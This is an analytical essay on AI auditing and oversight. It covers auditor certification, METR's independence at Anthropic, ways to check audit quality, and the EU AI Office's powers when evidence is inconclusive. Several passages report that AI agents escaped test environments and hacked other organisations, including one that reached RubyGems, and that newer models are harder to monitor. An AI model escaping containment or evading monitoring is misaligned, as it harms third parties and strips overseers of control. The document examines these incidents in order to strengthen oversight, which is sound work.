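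ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements, including impartiality, for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body can in turn check the certifier, and UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for these certifiers. No other kind of AI audit has such a complete chain of checks. But these certifiers judge how a company manages its AI, not whether a particular safeguard works.

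The British government wants to make AI assurance a profession. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, counted more than 524 companies in the country's market and estimated that the market was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. The ministry considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms, and chose to start with the professionals, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Tech Monitor reports that the government considered process certification too complex, slow and expensive for now. Accreditation would depend on technical standards that are still few and narrow, according to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*.

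A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. In its first year, it is due to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that auditors need from clients (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026)). Starting with people makes sense, because an examiner can check whether someone understands sampling or jailbreaks before anyone agrees how to audit a filter. However, techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry advisory group on behalf of companies that build, buy and deploy AI, so some of the companies that auditors will examine are helping to shape the profession.

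### Who qualifies under the White House accord

The six companies that must hire auditors by 31 December 2026 have no comparable rules to follow. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review.

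Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would profit from a rule that favoured accredited firms. That is a reason for some caution about her recommendation of accreditation "where appropriate", but the gap she identifies exists whether or not her firm gains from filling it. Accountants have a similar interest. AICPA, their US professional body, has announced a joint service that combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with a certification of its AI agents and retests them every quarter.

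Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals automatically qualify for every part of an AI audit. Technical evaluators know how to attack a model, while accountants know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. An audit of the biology filter would need both groups, as well as biologists. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest too, since it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

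### The dispute over METR's role at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in September 2026 that the company would embed outside evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for such a role.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm would have to turn down a client under such conditions. METR also accepts free tokens (the units in which AI companies charge for their models), which can be worth millions of dollars.

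Gyges then examines a $10 million grant that METR received from a programme at RAND, a US research institute. The money came from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former chief executive now works there. Gyges suspects that the donors intended the money for METR but admits to having no proof. Because the grant links Anthropic's investors to METR only through intermediaries, it is weaker evidence of influence than the tokens, which come straight from the companies under evaluation.

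METR addresses some of this in its published policies. It is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot accept gifts made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to disclose in each assessment any conflict of interest it could not remove. It also acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens". Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR would meet this test more clearly if it paid for the tokens, and it could probably afford to, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

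An auditor's small staff is a problem only for some tasks. METR had about 35 employees when Gyges wrote, and six of its researchers now work inside Anthropic, which employs thousands of people. Six researchers cannot supervise everything the company does, but they can check a few important claims thoroughly.

METR has published disagreements with Anthropic, which is some evidence of its independence. In May it rejected Anthropic's argument on automated research, and in November it thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they had not. For the November review, METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. But readers can't learn from such disclosures about criticism that METR itself chooses to leave out, as it sometimes did in its study of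 the four companies.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor. A supervisor works for the government and can order changes, whereas METR can only publish, and Gyges expects Anthropic to remove evaluators who cause too much trouble. METR did not ask for this comparison. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older statement, explained that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR is well placed to produce evidence about Anthropic, but a public authority should decide what Anthropic must do in response.

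### Telling a good audit from a bad one

An independent auditor can still do poor work. Four proposals would check the quality of audits, but none fully solves the problem while evaluation methods remain unsettled.

An audit standards board would write common rules for planning, documenting and reporting audits. It could require auditors to settle their assumptions before a test, record software errors and publish any changes made to the report after the company read the draft. These rules are useful under any method, and an auditor who breaks them has probably done bad work. But an auditor could follow them all and still test the biology filter with 300 requests that no attacker would send. If the board also prescribed the requests, it might commit every auditor to a poor test for years. The board would also need auditors to publish much of their evidence, for the reasons Cotra gives.

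An oversight body could be modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects firms that audit US-listed companies and can penalise them. Its inspectors would read the auditor's files to check whether the auditor had run the tests described in the report, ignored an inconvenient result or softened a conclusion after a call from the client. This would expose negligence and dishonesty, which a standards board has no power to investigate. But the inspectors would be no better able than the auditor to settle whether the right correlation was 0.4 or 0.5. They would also come from the same small pool of experts, and each inspection would give more people access to dangerous material.

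Having a second team repeat the audit is the only one of the four proposals that directly tests the conclusion. If two teams with the same access disagree, at least one is wrong or the method leaves too much to judgement. Agreement is harder to interpret because both teams may make the same mistake. If each team overlooks a serious fault 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both overlook it 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both overlook it 12% of the time (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). The second team should therefore choose its own requests, use different testing tools and not see the first team's results until it has finished.

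A repeat audit roughly doubles the cost and takes up more of the company's time. A regulator could reduce the cost by repeating a random fifth of all audits, or only the parts that decided the conclusion. Auditors would take more care if they did not know which audits the regulator would repeat.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading how independent an audit of an AI agent is, instead of just calling the auditor independent. An audit gets three grades from 0 to 3, and the lowest of them counts:

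| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the testing system shares with the audited one | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The people who run the audited system | The same model family, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Logs that the provider could rewrite |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with an outside witness, which the provider could still have faked beforehand |
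| 3 | A third party, which appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No AI component | Records from secure hardware that also prevents such faking |

The overall grade is the lowest grade, because one weakness can ruin an audit. A regulator-appointed auditor who used the audited company's model to study the system's own account of its behaviour would get a 0 overall. If nobody discloses what the two systems share, the second grade cannot exceed 1.

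On this scale, METR's work at Anthropic would probably get a 2 for control. METR takes no fee, but no third party appoints it or guarantees its access. Any conclusion that rested on Anthropic's ordinary logs would get at most a 1 overall. It would get a 0 if METR had used one of Anthropic's models to analyse those logs and nobody had repeated the analysis.

The grades reveal hidden dependence, and an auditor can assign them before anyone agrees on test methods. But they do not measure quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". The levels are also not comparable across columns, so splitting one level in two could change an audit's overall grade even if the audit stayed the same.

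Until methods settle, the best arrangement would be an oversight body that inspects auditors' files and commissions repeat audits at random. It could require the three grades in every report and plant faults to measure how many each auditor finds. It would catch many bad audits, but it could not certify that the rest were good.

### What internal audit can add

Companies can also audit themselves between outside audits. The internal audit team should be separate from the people who build and run the safeguards. It can test the biology filter on the day of an update, whereas an outside auditor may arrive months later. It can also read material that the company would never release and track a fault until someone repairs it.

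An internal audit team is vulnerable to pressure because the company controls its members' pay and careers. If a release is worth billions of dollars, a manager may press the team to call a serious fault minor. Companies usually guard against this by having the head of internal audit report to a board committee, and only that committee can dismiss the head. The board committee that the White House accord calls for would protect the team only if it received the original findings, because managers could tone down a summary.

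Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations suggest that the choice of testing tools can matter more than who employs the auditor. They modelled four categories of fault that an AI agent had missed. An internal team that used the agent's own model family and ordinary logs found and reported 5.9% of the faults in two categories and none in the other two. An outside firm that used the same model family with better records reached 8.9% in three of the four categories. An internal team with separate testing tools and tamper-proof records reached 52% to 60%. These percentages depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose rather than measured, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports a fault it has found, which could be far lower in a company that punishes bad news.

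An outside auditor can use the internal team's work without simply trusting it. AS 2201, the PCAOB's standard for auditing financial controls, allows this if the internal auditors are competent and objective, and calls for the outside auditor to do more of the work where the risk is higher. For the biology filter, the outside auditor could rely on the internal team's monthly count of wrongly blocked questions after repeating the count on a sample. The outside auditor should do the test for dangerous answers from scratch, because it matters too much to rely on the internal team's results.

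The outside auditor should also get every finding the internal team made during the year, with its date and the managers' response. If the internal team reported in March that the filter failed on one route to the model and the fault was still there in June, the company knew about the risk and accepted it. A test in June would reveal the fault but not that managers had known about it for three months.

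## What authorities can decide on inconclusive evidence

Suppose an auditor disclaims a conclusion on Anthropic's biology filter because its miss rate could be above or below the promised 5%. The authority still has to decide what happens to Fable 5. If it leaves the model on the market while waiting for a better test, it has in effect allowed the model for a few more months. If it suspends the model until there is a better test, hospitals and researchers may lose a useful tool for no reason.

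### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. Fable 5 therefore stays on the market if the authority has to prove that the filter fails, but not if Anthropic has to prove that the filter works. A legislature that assigns the burden is choosing in advance whether it would rather risk leaving a model with a failing filter on the market or removing one whose filter works.

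The two mistakes can have very different costs. Suppose that over a year an inadequate filter would cause €900 million of harm on average, and that blocking all biology questions would cost users €100 million if the filter was adequate. Suppose also that the authority's experts put the chance that the filter is inadequate at 20%.

| Decision (invented figures) | Chance that it is a mistake | Cost of the mistake | Expected cost |
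|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the filter as it is | 20% | €900 million | €180 million |
| Block all biology questions | 80% | €100 million | €80 million |

Blocking is the better decision here, even though the filter is probably adequate. An authority that had to show the filter was more likely than not inadequate would have to allow it, at an extra expected cost of €100 million.

A restriction is worthwhile when the chance that the safeguard is inadequate exceeds *R*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the cost of wrongly allowing and *R* the cost of wrongly restricting. In the example, that threshold is 10%. A stricter filter that would cost users €20 million if it proved unnecessary is worthwhile above about 2%, while withdrawing the model, at €600 million, is worthwhile only above 40%. Milder measures therefore need less evidence. At 20%, the authority could justify the stricter filter but not the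 withdrawal, provided the filter would remove the danger.

A temporary restriction is often better than a final decision. If a two-month test would settle the matter, the expected cost is about €13 million if biology questions are blocked during the test and about €30 million if they are allowed. Both are much lower than the expected cost of committing to one policy for the whole year.

The weak point of this calculation is the 20% probability that the filter is inadequate. An audit can provide an upper bound on the miss rate, but not this probability. Experts could also easily disagree about the harm by a factor of ten. But if an authority refuses to estimate these figures, its decision still implies values for them, and others can't challenge those values because they were never written down.

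The authority should also consider why the evidence is inconclusive. If the audit was inconclusive because Anthropic refused to switch the filter off for the auditor, a rule that favours the company would reward the refusal, so the authority should hold the gap in evidence against the company. It should be more lenient where no known test could have filled the gap.

### What the AI Office can do

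The European Commission's AI Office has had a range of powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The evidence they require varies:

| Step | What the Commission needs | Possible use on the filter (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | A question about compliance | Ask why Anthropic considers a 5% miss rate acceptable |
| Request for information (AI Act, Article 91) | A stated purpose | Demand the results of every internal test |
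| Its own evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information from the provider, or a systemic risk to investigate | Run the same requests with the filter on and off |
| Required mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | Restore the broader filter that Fable 5 had at launch |
| Interim measures (Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5) | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Keep a new model version off the market |
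| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | A case that the step is necessary and appropriate | Withdraw Fable 5 from the EU |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement | Fine the company for never testing the fallback model |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes dialogue as the Office's "first tool of choice". Dialogue requires the least evidence, but it can end without the company committing to anything.

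The AI Office sent its first **requests for information** on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

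As Virkkunen described them, these questions are mostly procedural. A company could answer all four without disclosing how often its biology filter fails. But the answers should show which tests exist, and the Office can then demand the results. The Commission can fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

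OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after their AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. Both companies voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

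On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

**Evaluations** by the Commission could provide the evidence that an audit lacks, because the Commission can compel access that an auditor has to negotiate. Staff are the main constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR has six researchers at Anthropic alone, so the unit could staff teams of that size at six companies and would then have nobody left. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for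 supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

**Required mitigation** is the power that best fits an inconclusive audit, because it requires only a "serious and substantiated concern", not proof that a safeguard fails. A miss rate between 3% and 9% in the Commission's own test of the filter would arguably be enough to demand a stricter one. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that after an escape, regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

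The Commission can also avoid the argument over evidence. Before it requires a measure, it may open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments. The Commission can then make these binding and declare that no further action is needed. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies without any formal finding that they broke the rules. This helps when the science is unsettled, since Anthropic, for example, could agree to a stricter filter without admitting that the old one failed. But an evasive company could benefit just as much by offering vague commitments, so a commitment should contain a claim that a test can disprove, such as a limit on how many testers get usable help.

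Under Article 6 of its Regulation 2026/1755, the European Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, if the measures prove ineffective, or if the systemic risk changes significantly. This makes it less risky to accept a commitment on incomplete evidence.

Under Article 5 of the same Regulation, the Commission can order **interim measures** in urgent cases, even before it opens proceedings. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. Danger alone does not justify them, because the Commission also needs a prima facie finding, which means that the company appears to have broken the law on the evidence available so far.

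An inconclusive audit can sometimes supply that finding. If the auditor could not reach a conclusion because Anthropic had never tested whether Opus 5 is a safe fallback, the failure to test may itself breach Article 55, whatever the true risk. Authorities will find such cases easier to win than disputes over a miss rate. But they should not base all their enforcement on such cases, because companies would then learn to produce tests instead of improving safety, much as the platforms learned to document their compliance.

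Article 5 does not limit how long interim measures last, so a temporary measure could outlast the model it concerns. The Regulation guarantees at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, but this guarantee does not cover interim measures. The Commission should therefore state in each order when the measure ends and what test result would lead it to lift the measure earlier.

**Withdrawal** is the most drastic option. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (quoted by Cornelißen). Oddly, Article 93 requires a serious and substantiated concern for mitigation but not for withdrawal, which only has to be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect more evidence for the harsher step. Pandit doubts that withdrawal prevents repetition, because a provider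 can say that it has shut down the model and now uses another one.

**Fines** can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission must give the provider preliminary findings and consider its reply, and must impose the fine within five years of the conduct. Because a fine punishes a past failing, the Commission can wait for better evidence before imposing one, but it often cannot wait before taking a measure to protect people.

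### Permission in stages

An authority can also limit how many people depend on a system while evidence accumulates. For example, a health authority might let an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

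No one would first have to agree on a laboratory test that predicts how well an AI prescribes. In the first stage, physicians must approve the AI's prescriptions, which protects patients and also shows how often the AI errs. If the AI prescribed wrongly 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one error in 100 patients would be 99.4%. If physicians found no errors in 100 patients, the authority could say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 3%. If they found none in 500, it could say the rate was below about 0.6%.

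Acne suits this method because errors should appear within weeks, a physician can usually recognise them, and a patient can stop using a cream. The method also depends on physicians actually checking the AI's prescriptions. If they approve whatever it proposes, 500 reviews without a reported error are not evidence that it is safe, so the authority could occasionally insert a wrong prescription to see whether they catch it. The authority should also decide beforehand which error rate would bring back the earlier, stricter stage, because otherwise a company could gain more freedom just by reaching the 500th patient.

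Anthropic also narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in stages after launch, but no authority set those stages or decided what evidence would justify moving to the next one.

### Checking the outcome instead of the method

Bank supervisors faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Banks had built their own models to forecast how much they could lose on the markets, and supervisors could not agree on one correct method. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, let banks use these models and had supervisors count how often the forecasts failed.

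Each day, the bank states a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | What follows | Chance if the model is accurate | Chance if losses exceed the forecast twice as often as promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
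| 0 to 4 | Green | Normally nothing | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | The bank normally has to hold more capital, rising with each exception | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | The supervisor presumes that the model is wrong | About 1 in 4,000 | 3% |

The yellow zone is a rule for acting on inconclusive evidence. Seven exceptions could result from a bad model or bad luck, and the supervisor can act without finding out which. To avoid an increase in its capital requirement, the bank has to show that its model is sound. The extra capital also absorbs losses if the model turns out to be wrong, so the increase is itself a mitigation measure. Banks know in advance how large the increase will be for each number of exceptions.

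The test still misses a lot. A model has a 44% chance of a green result even if losses exceed its forecast twice as often as they should. The test also counts a loss slightly above the forecast the same as one that ruins the bank, and results from a calm year are little evidence of how the model would perform in a crash.

An authority could use the same idea for a school chatbot. If the supplier promised that 99% of urgent alerts would reach a trained adult within five minutes, the authority could count how many of the last 250 were late. If five to nine were late, the supplier would have to pay for staff to read flagged conversations every day. If the count reached ten, the service would be suspended. The supplier could use any detector and software it liked. This would work for late alerts because the logs record them, but it would not reveal disclosures that the detector missed.

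### Harm that is too rare to count

Neither method works for a harm like a biological attack, because both require failures that happen often enough to count and are small enough to tolerate. If a safeguard left a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, there would still be a 59% chance of no catastrophe in five years. At 1% a year, that chance would be 95%. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a year, an authority would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, but the model would be obsolete within two or three years.

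Limiting the first stage to 100 users would reduce the number of people who could misuse a model, but one user might be enough to cause harm. No one could then reverse that harm in the way a physician can stop a prescription.

Authorities could instead count warning signs, such as successful jailbreaks or agents escaping from test environments, which happen often enough to show a trend. But nobody knows how many escapes correspond to one catastrophe, and a company that faced restrictions after its tenth escape would have a reason to stop looking for them. The Basel banking rules avoid the second problem because a bank's trading losses appear in its accounts anyway. AI incidents would need to be recorded in a similar way, so that companies could not leave them out.

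For rare catastrophes, the decision depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. If a failure would cost €100 billion and a restriction €100 million, the restriction is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds about 0.1%. No available audit can distinguish a chance of 0.1% from one of 1%. It makes sense to put the burden on the company before release whenever a model might be able to give expert-level help with a weapon. The company could meet it most convincingly by showing that the model lacks this ability, or that getting past the safeguards takes more time than the model's help would save. This rule would keep some harmless models off the market, perhaps for years, which is a reason to reserve it for a few kinds of harm and to have elected politicians choose them.

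### Unpredictable decisions and political pressure

Companies can reasonably object that they don't know what the AI Office will demand. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law does not specify precisely how serious an incident has to be before companies must report it. OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a public software repository.

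The reach of these powers is also unclear. The AI Act exempts research, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation. The criteria are uncertain too, because providers partly set their own and, as Martino Lena adds, decide when to stop testing.

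Detailed rules would make decisions more predictable, but they could also commit everyone to a poor test. Basel supervisors took a middle course by fixing the consequences and leaving the method open. The AI Office could likewise publish what it will normally do if a provider refuses access, if two sound methods disagree about a limit, or if an evaluation finds that a safeguard misses more than the provider promised. Deployers would also benefit. Cornelißen already advises project managers to treat the loss of a model in the EU as a separate risk and to have a fallback in mind.

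Political pressure is harder to deal with because the AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also conducts the EU's trade and foreign policy. Virkkunen has said that the EU will keep enforcing its rules while it seeks an international agreement on AI security, which the US government resists, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Wanting US agreement gives the Commission a motive to go easy on American companies. On the other side, Uuk reports that three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers have urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Nothing in the public record shows that either kind of pressure has changed a decision.

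Inconclusive evidence makes such pressure harder to detect, because an official can defend either outcome. To guard against it, the Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, could publish its estimate of the risk before the Commission decides. The Commission could still disagree, but it would have to explain why. A company can also challenge a formal decision in court. Neither protection applies to dialogue between the Office and a company. If the Office accepts a weak safeguard in a private meeting, there is no decision to read or appeal, so the Office should at least publish which safeguards it discussed and what the company agreed to change.
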